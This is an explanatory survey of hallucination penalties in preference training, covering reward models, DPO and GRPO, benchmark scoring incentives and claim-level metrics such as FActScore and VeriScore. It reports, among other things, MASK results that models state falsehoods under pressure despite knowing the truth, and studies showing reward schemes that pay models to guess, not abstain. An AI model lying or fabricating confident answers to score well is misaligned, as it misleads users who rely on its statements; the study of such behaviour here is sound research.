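# Penalising hallucination when language models are trained from preferences: measurement, side effects and whether the gains carry over between benchmarks

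## What is a hallucination penalty, and where does it act in preference training?

A hallucination penalty, or factuality penalty, is any part of a language model's training signal that lowers an answer's score because the answer contains false or unsupported claims. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the text of a very large corpus, then adjust it in post-training until its answers are useful to people. Much of post-training is preference training, in which people, or other models in their place, compare answers and the developers make the model more likely to produce the kind that wins. People can easily prefer an answer that contains an invented fact, so preference training alone does not ensure that answers are true, and the penalty is an attempt to correct this.

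### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. This definition excludes fiction, such as a dragon in a short story, although Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, allow for a grey zone in creative work, where users may value the invention.

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of hallucination. One kind, extrinsic hallucination, has no support in the training data or in general knowledge of the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

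An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the prompt or an accompanying document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where the games took place according to that document. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but still a hallucination, because the question was about the document's content.

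Older work on tasks such as summarisation uses "extrinsic" differently, to mean anything in the output that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman keep this definition. Under it, a true statement can be an extrinsic hallucination because it came from outside the source.

Researchers disagree more about what the source should be when the user supplies no document. Bang and colleagues argue that it should be the training data. After the Paris games, a model whose training data end in September 2023 would still answer Tokyo when asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place. They call this a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would include the Tokyo answer.

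In practice, penalties are closer to the second view. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the training data, yet its training program compares answers with web pages. The Tokyo answer would lose its reward when compared with a page about Paris. That seems right for a user, but it means that such a penalty also punishes out-of-date knowledge. The word "hallucination" in a paper's title therefore does not show which of the two its training reduced.

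A reasoning error is a different fault from a hallucination. A model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5 has all the information it needs but makes a mistake in the working. Alansari and Luqman, following an earlier survey, classify this example as a hallucination, calling it a "logical inconsistency". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* argues against grouping the two together. It reserves the term "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and it treats systematic reasoning failures separately. The narrower definition is better for penalties, because a program that looks claims up in documents is little help against bad arithmetic. The distinction is not always clear, though, since Kalai and colleagues' example of an intrinsic hallucination, a model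 that counts two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", looks much like a reasoning error.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true, so a false statement is not necessarily a lie. They first give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false. They then ask about the same point three times in neutral terms and look for consistent answers to identify the model's belief. Among the models they compared in early 2025, none was honest in more than 46% of cases, while highly capable models tended to answer over 70% of the neutral questions correctly, so models evidently do not always state the truth when they know it.

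The neutral questions do not always reveal what a model believes, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model considers true. A factuality penalty can be applied without knowing this. A checker that is given only the finished answer lowers the score for lies and hallucinations alike, so if false claims fall after training, researchers cannot tell from that which of the two became rarer.

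### How preference training works

In an invented example, someone asks a model for a short biography of the botanist Ilse Marant. The answer makes five claims: she was born in Ghent in 1871, studied in Leuven, catalogued the mosses of the Ardennes, published a book on the local flora in 1909, and died in 1940. Reliable sources confirm the last four claims but give her birth year as 1874.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard procedure. It starts from a model that already follows instructions. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

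$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The probability that a person prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns that difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so if the person who compared two biographies of Marant did not look up her year of birth, the comparison contains no information about the error.

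The language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, then trains against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy may move towards any text that the reward model overrates, and when $\beta$ is very high, the policy barely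 moves.

When a factuality penalty is used, the KL term can also help preserve correct answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues use the reward to make false answers less probable and rely on the KL term to keep correct answers about as probable as they were at the start. They trained the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B (8 and 4 billion parameters), setting $\beta$ to 0.001 for the larger model and 0.003 for the smaller.

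Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It works on pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. DPO is usually offline, meaning that developers collect the pairs once and train on them. It therefore corrects errors in the collected answers, but after some training the policy may make different ones.

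Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an online method, which means that the policy keeps writing fresh answers as it changes. For each prompt it writes a group of $n$ answers. Each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far any single update can go, and GRPO keeps the KL term. GRPO judges each answer against the others in its group, so it does not need a critic, an extra network, typically as large as the policy, that other algorithms use to estimate how good an answer should be.

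Suppose the policy writes four biographies of Marant. Three give the correct date, 1874, and one gives 1871. The reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58, and the false answer has about −1.73. If a gentler reward gives the false answer 0.8 because four of its five claims are true, the advantages are the same. When the error is the only thing that varies within a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The size does matter when rewards also vary for other reasons, or in a variant of GRPO that omits the division. In that variant, the false answer would receive −0.75 under the harsh reward and −0.15 under the gentle one.

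The advantage applies to the whole answer, so "Leuven" and "mosses" lose probability along with the wrong date, "1871". But the same true claims also occur in the three clean answers, and because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the pushes on those claims roughly cancel, while the pushes on the two dates do not. If all four answers contained an error and scored 0, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group about Marant's birth.

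### Where the penalty can enter

A hallucination penalty can act earliest in the choice of preference pairs. In the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) built pairs for DPO by sampling ten answers to each prompt and scoring them with VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into single claims and looks for evidence for each. They then took the pair with the widest gap in factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. The gap had to be above 0.1, and the two answers had to be nearly equal in length because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and DPO would otherwise teach the model to be brief.

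Under these rules the Marant answer, with a precision of 0.8, can be the rejected half of a pair whose chosen half has the right year and a precision of 1. DPO then makes the Marant answer less probable. But the effect of the false date depends heavily on the other claims in the answer and on the answer it is paired with. If the same date appears in a biography of fifty claims, all the others true, precision is 0.98, which is too close to a perfect answer to form a pair. Paired with a less accurate biography at 0.8, the fifty-claim biography would be the chosen answer, and DPO would raise the probability of a text containing the false date, 1871.

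Developers can also place the penalty inside the reward model. They might ask the people who compare answers to look up every date, or use a checker to reverse the label whenever the preferred answer contains a false claim. A reward model trained on those labels should score the Marant answer lower than its corrected version. If the corrected version wins 88% of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between their scores at two points, and that gap affects every later update to the policy.

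An ordinary reward model scores the text without consulting any documents. Unless it learned the relevant fact during its own training, it has only surface features to help it choose between "1871" and "1874". Chen, Kulikov and colleagues similarly argue that even the strongest language models struggle to judge long answers, because they are themselves prone to hallucination. An ordinary reward model may usefully learn to mark down answers that look made up, but a plausible year with one wrong digit would not stand out.

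A verifier avoids this problem by checking an answer's claims against sources when it scores the answer. It is a program, usually a language model with retrieved documents, and its score can replace the reward model's. In the method of Chen, Asai and colleagues, a search program picks passages from stored web pages, and a larger language model (Qwen3-32B) looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any and 1 if it finds none. The Marant answer receives 0, as would an entirely invented biography.

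The penalty depends on whether the verifier tests for contradiction or support. If no retrieved passage mentions Marant's birth, a test for contradiction won't penalise the incorrect year, 1871. A test for support, such as VeriScore's, would penalise it, but would also penalise the correct year.

Developers can instead add the verifier's score to other terms. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combine factual precision with a reward for detail and a judge's verdict on whether the answer is better than a reference model's. The size of the penalty then affects which answer gets the higher total reward. The false date lowers the Marant answer's precision score, but if the judge prefers that answer to the reference for its prose, and prefers the reference to a correct but duller biography, a large enough weight on the verdict gives the false answer the higher total.

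Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a verifier in this way and has no learned preference model at the point where the penalty acts. Strictly speaking, some of it is no longer training from preferences, but it belongs to the same subject because the verifier's score replaces $r(x,y)$ in the same objective, with the same KL term and often the same algorithm. Lambert also treats the reward model as optional where a program can check the result.

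The methods also share components. VeriScore selects preference pairs in one experiment and supplies the online reward in the next, and the judge's verdict in the Meta reward is itself a preference between two answers. The methods also share a weakness, since a biography that leaves out Marant's year of birth would pass the contradiction test as easily as one that gets it right.

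## Why does ordinary preference training not remove fabrication by itself?

Preference training removes some fabrication even without a factuality penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a hallucination rate of 41% for the base model GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 using human preferences. Both rates are for "closed-domain" tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input. The difference between them does not isolate the effect of preferences, because OpenAI fine-tuned the models on example answers that people had written before training them on comparisons between answers.

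Closed-domain tasks are also unusually easy to judge, because the judge has the source text. Kalai and colleagues also credit preference methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which many judges would recognise, but few judges would recognise a wrong birth year for an obscure botanist.

### What judges reward

Suppose judges compare two biographies of Ilse Marant, the invented botanist born in 1874. One says she was born in 1871, and the other says the 1870s. One judge in ten looks the year up and always rejects the false one, while the rest prefer the exact year 80% of the time because it looks better informed. The biography with the false year then wins 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores it about 0.94 points above the vaguer, true one. The true biography would win more often only if more than 37.5% of judges looked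 the year up. A reward model that cannot distinguish 1871 from 1874 will also tend to reward exact years in general, so the policy learns to supply them whether or not they are correct.

The percentages are invented, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide some evidence that a judge can prefer the less accurate answer. They compared two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks that call for long factual answers. VeriScore counted the supported claims, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed the instructions better.

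| Model | Average factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, which might justify the judge's choice. But R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3, at lower precision, and still won slightly more than half the comparisons. The mismatch between preference and precision is clearer on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. QwQ and Qwen 2.5 gave almost the same number of supported claims there (8.8 and 8.9), but QwQ's precision was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5, so its answers contained many more unsupported claims. The judge still preferred QwQ 75.7% of the time.

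The judge may have preferred QwQ's answers because they were better organised or closer to the question, rather than because of the false details. The judge was a language model, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no people check the answers because of the cost, which they put at $4 per long answer based on an earlier estimate. At that price, checking both answers in 100,000 comparisons would cost $800,000, which helps explain why ordinary preference data contain so little checking.

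### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Even judges who knew every correct answer would not stop fabrication if they gave a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models use this kind of scoring, and that developers therefore end up with models that guess.

Their argument starts with pretraining, where it explains why a model would produce false statements even if its training text contained none. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and some false ($\mathcal{E}$). The pretrained model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Half the test statements for this classifier come from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share that the classifier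 gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of false statements among those the model generates satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. The classifier can also reject valid statements, because the model gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model puts as much total probability on the rejected statements as the training text does. The model's probability on the valid ones adds up to at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest of that total falls on false statements. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from this form of calibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

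Birthdays are a clear example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear repeatedly in the training data.

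A model can avoid hallucinating despite the bound. One that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be badly calibrated in the sense above. Post-training could move a model in that direction, and the second half of the argument covers why it does not go far enough.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. For a stranger's birthday, $p$ is 1/365. A model that guesses on 1,000 such questions gives about three correct answers and 997 false ones, and still scores higher than a model that always abstains.

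Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues suspect that its rubric may score an admission of ignorance below a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. Of the ten, WildBench is the closest to preference training, because both rely on judgements of an answer's general quality.

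Kalai and colleagues' main example uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They compare o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. The percentages are shares of all questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

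o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24%. If the two models know roughly the same facts, then gpt-5-thinking-mini would have been wrong on most of the questions where it abstained. That assumption is uncertain, since the models differ in much more than their willingness to guess.

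A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the incentive more directly by applying a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. Errors and accuracy both fell in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

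They then stated in the prompt how much credit an abstention would earn, and scored the answers accordingly. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every setting. But at the setting that gave no credit for abstaining, they changed the safeguard so that the model chose the better of its two answers. The improvement there therefore shows the value of a second attempt and has little to do with abstention.

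### Objections to the guessing argument

The argument explains how developers choose between models better than it explains what happens during preference training. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a benchmark changes a model's weights directly only when developers also train on it. Otherwise it influences which finished models they release and promote. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers also use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so benchmarks affect training indirectly. This is plausible, but their experiment measures the scores, not how developers make those choices.

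Ravikumar agrees that benchmarks should stop giving zero for an abstention, but calls the reform "necessary, not sufficient". He relies partly on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) about idealised systems that answer every paraphrase of a question consistently. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, so it needs some way to say "I don't know". He grants that current language models do not meet the theorem's conditions. He also writes that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, even though the main benchmarks kept their scoring. Reform therefore does not seem necessary for narrowing the gap, though it might be necessary to close it completely. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini supports this view, since that model abstains on half of SimpleQA and has lower accuracy than o4-mini.

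Kalai and colleagues argue that abstention will still matter as models become more knowledgeable. They acknowledge that some models already score close to 100% on SimpleQA, but point out that some questions have no available answer however well a model searches. A test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess each time the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mostly concerns a single question with a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". This is the limit that matters most for preference training. The writer of a long biography has other choices, such as leaving out a doubtful date or giving only the decade. Whether those choices score well depends on how the judge values detail, so in long answers the preference for detail is hard to separate from the incentive to guess.

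### When the training reward pays for guesses

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the effects of a training reward that scores answers in this way. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. No judge compared answers, so a judge's preference for detail or confidence could not have influenced the result.

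They tested the models on unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and 246 competition problems they had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. On the word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% after it. Refusals fell for every model on every set, and the final rate was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and set.

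The guessing argument predicts this loss, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the unanswerable word problems before training. The scoring was also strict, since a response counted as a refusal only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know". A response that identified the missing condition and then answered under an assumption was therefore counted as a hallucination.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, although this training contained only mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of solvable school problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after the ordinary training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused just 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and did not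 refuse most unanswerable questions until they made up 30% of its training data.

The 99% figure does not show how many answerable factual questions the model would now refuse, because all of the study's solvable test questions were mathematical. Some of the training signal was also wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample to be correct. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have been rewarded for refusing a problem it could have solved.

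A learned reward model could produce the same effect if judges rank refusals no higher than wrong answers. Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may contain too few refusals, or fail to reward them, but they did not test this.

### Whether reasoning models fabricate more

QwQ and R1 had lower factual precision than their counterparts on all six benchmarks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest this is because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code and neglect factuality. The hallucination tax and two results that Ravikumar reports fit that explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets, though the average comes from only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that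 were not available, even though the training problems involved no tools.

Long reasoning need not have this effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward for factuality to train an 8-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, which raised its average precision on the six benchmarks from 45.0% to 68.1%.

Some released models were exceptions from the start. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, perhaps because they could use their reasoning to recognise what they did not know. A later reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model. OpenAI states that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors "especially when reasoning", but gives no figures with that claim.

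Newer reasoning models still guess too readily when errors are heavily penalised. In their SimpleQA experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, Kalai and colleagues included settings equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, and they stated the scoring in the prompt. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at both settings, so each would have done better by never answering. With the 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the model's attempted answers were right. The experiment had no non-reasoning counterparts, so it cannot show whether reasoning training caused the overconfidence.

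## How is a hallucination rate defined?

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to 26% of all questions. Those wrong answers made up 54% of the questions it attempted, and 33% of the questions it either got wrong or did not attempt. A paper could report any of these figures as the model's hallucination rate. Long answers need different definitions, because a single answer can contain both true and false claims.

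### Short answers

Suppose a model answers $c$ questions correctly, $p$ partly correctly and $w$ wrongly, and abstains on $a$. The rates in the SimpleQA example all have $w$ as their numerator:

$$\frac{w}{c+p+w+a} \qquad\qquad \frac{w}{c+p+w} \qquad\qquad \frac{w}{p+w+a}$$

From left to right, the denominators are all questions, attempted questions, and questions not answered correctly. Chen, Asai and colleagues divide by all questions in their short-answer tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by the questions not answered correctly. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. The company's page for the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula.

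The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models that answer the same 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Abstained | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong, over all questions | 20% | 16% |
| Wrong, over attempted questions | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| Wrong, over questions not answered correctly | 40% | 80% |

Model B makes fewer errors because it knows more. But it guesses on 16 of the 20 questions it cannot get right, whereas model A guesses on only 20 of its 50. The rate over attempted questions measures how often a model's answers are false. The AA-Omniscience rate better shows whether a model abstains when it does not know, which is the behaviour that many penalties are meant to change.

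Real models show a similar pattern. Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. The models' accuracies were 16% and 39%, so Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. But the two were about equally unreliable when they attempted an answer. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's attempts and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

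The AA-Omniscience rate also depends less on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. If the benchmark dropped 40 of the questions that model B answered correctly, its rate over all questions would rise from 16% to 27%, while its AA-Omniscience rate would stay at 80%. Artificial Analysis made this kind of change in version 1.1, when it removed "saturated" questions. The drawback is that the denominator is small for a very accurate model. Model B's 80% comes from only 20 questions, and it would fall to 60% if the model abstained on four of the questions it got wrong.

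If a model always abstains, its hallucination rate is zero when measured over all questions or over questions not answered correctly, and undefined when measured over attempted questions. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report accuracy and an index, $100(c-w)/(c+p+w+a)$, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Model A scores 30 on this index and model B scores 64, so B ranks higher despite its higher hallucination rate. The index does not fully solve the problem of abstention, because a model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

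A model can lower its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by being less precise, as well as by abstaining, because partly correct answers are included in the denominator but not the numerator. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, mixes up these denominators. It describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% for accuracy and 88% for hallucination. Correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to 142% of the same total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*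 correctly interprets the 88% as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

The denominator also affects how large an improvement looks. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, before and after training it with their all-or-nothing reward. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, a relative cut of 62%. As a share of attempted questions, they fell from 77.7% to 59.8%, a relative cut of only 23%. The two cuts differ because the trained model abstained on 55% of questions.

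These figures come from a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required a best guess instead, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the error rate stayed at about 80%. Readers cannot interpret the rate without knowing whether the prompt allowed abstention.

### Long answers

For long answers, researchers usually count claims. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the evidence supports $s$ of them, its claim-level hallucination rate is $(n-s)/n$, which is one minus factual precision. The biography of Ilse Marant, with one false claim out of five, has a rate of 20%.

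The alternative is to count whole answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer 1 if it has no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. The share of answers that score 0 is an answer-level hallucination rate.

Answer-level rates rise as answers get longer. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 10% of five-claim answers contain an error, compared with 64% of fifty-claim answers. Before Wang and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 16 factual sentences per answer on their four benchmarks, and about 79% of its answers had at least one sentence that the evidence did not support. An answer-level rate makes sense where one error spoils the whole answer, but it is a poor way to compare models that write at different lengths.

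### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for claim-level scoring. It scores claims rather than sentences because 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Two later methods, SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) and VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), follow the same steps.

A language model splits the answer into short claims, and the number of claims is the denominator of the error rate. If "born in Ghent in 1871" counts as two claims instead of one, the Marant biography's error rate falls from 20% to 17%. Song and colleagues found that SAFE drew four overlapping claims from a remark about a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial true claims like this lower the rate without making the answer more accurate.

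FActScore splits each sentence into claims separately and leaves pronouns as they are. This does little harm because FActScore checks each biography against the Wikipedia article on that person. SAFE searches the web, where a claim about "his" film credits is useless as a query, so it has a language model rewrite vague references. The model then removes claims that seem irrelevant to the question.

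VeriScore avoids the rewriting by showing the language model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after. It also extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. One of Song and colleagues' examples compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. FActScore and SAFE would try to verify the comparison, find no support for it and count it against the answer. The difference is greatest in creative writing. VeriScore found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to story prompts, compared with 2.08 in the biographies GPT-4 wrote.

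To check a claim, FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the title, link and short extract from up to ten results, without opening the pages.

**Judging.** A language model reads each claim with its evidence and labels it. These labels can be wrong, but even perfect labels leave open which claims should count as hallucinations. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers, using the search results as evidence:

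| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

The hallucination rate is 3% if only contradicted claims count, and 45% if every claim without support counts. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so most of the claims in its rate are inconclusive rather than contradicted.

A similar problem affects "one minus FActScore". In the original study, annotators could also label a claim irrelevant, and irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, so one minus the score counts them as errors. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, had a FActScore of 71.5%. Of the remaining 28.5%, about 12 percentage points were unsupported claims and 16 were irrelevant ones. The irrelevant claims often appeared because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person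 being described.

**Aggregating.** FActScore calculates precision for each answer and averages over the prompts that the model answered:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answered prompts. The score excludes refusals, so a model can raise it by declining to write about obscure people. SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with a measure of recall.

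| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All | All, then rewritten and filtered for relevance | Verifiable claims only |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

Researchers also adapt these methods, so rates reported under the same name may be measured differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues report long-answer rates that they describe as equivalent to one minus FActScore precision, but they use their own prompt to extract claims with GPT-4.1, then check them with GPT-4.1-mini against ten short passages about the subject. Their prompt leaves out opinions and advice, as VeriScore does. It also has the model extract the factual content of hedged phrases such as "may be" if the claim can be traced to documentation or reputable reports. An answer that says Marant "may have been" born in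 1871 could therefore be marked down just like one that states the date outright.

### Why precision needs a measure of coverage

An answer can have perfect precision and still be inadequate. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an error-free answer with one correct fact has the same precision as an error-free answer with fifty, although the first is much easier to write. A penalty based on precision alone would therefore favour short answers.

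The simplest measure to report alongside precision is the number of supported claims. It needs no reference answer, and it can distinguish models with similar precision. In Min and colleagues' automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of abstentions alongside FActScore.

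However, counting supported claims does not show whether they answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. Such a model would have high precision and many supported claims. A count also gives Marant's main book the same weight as the name of her street.

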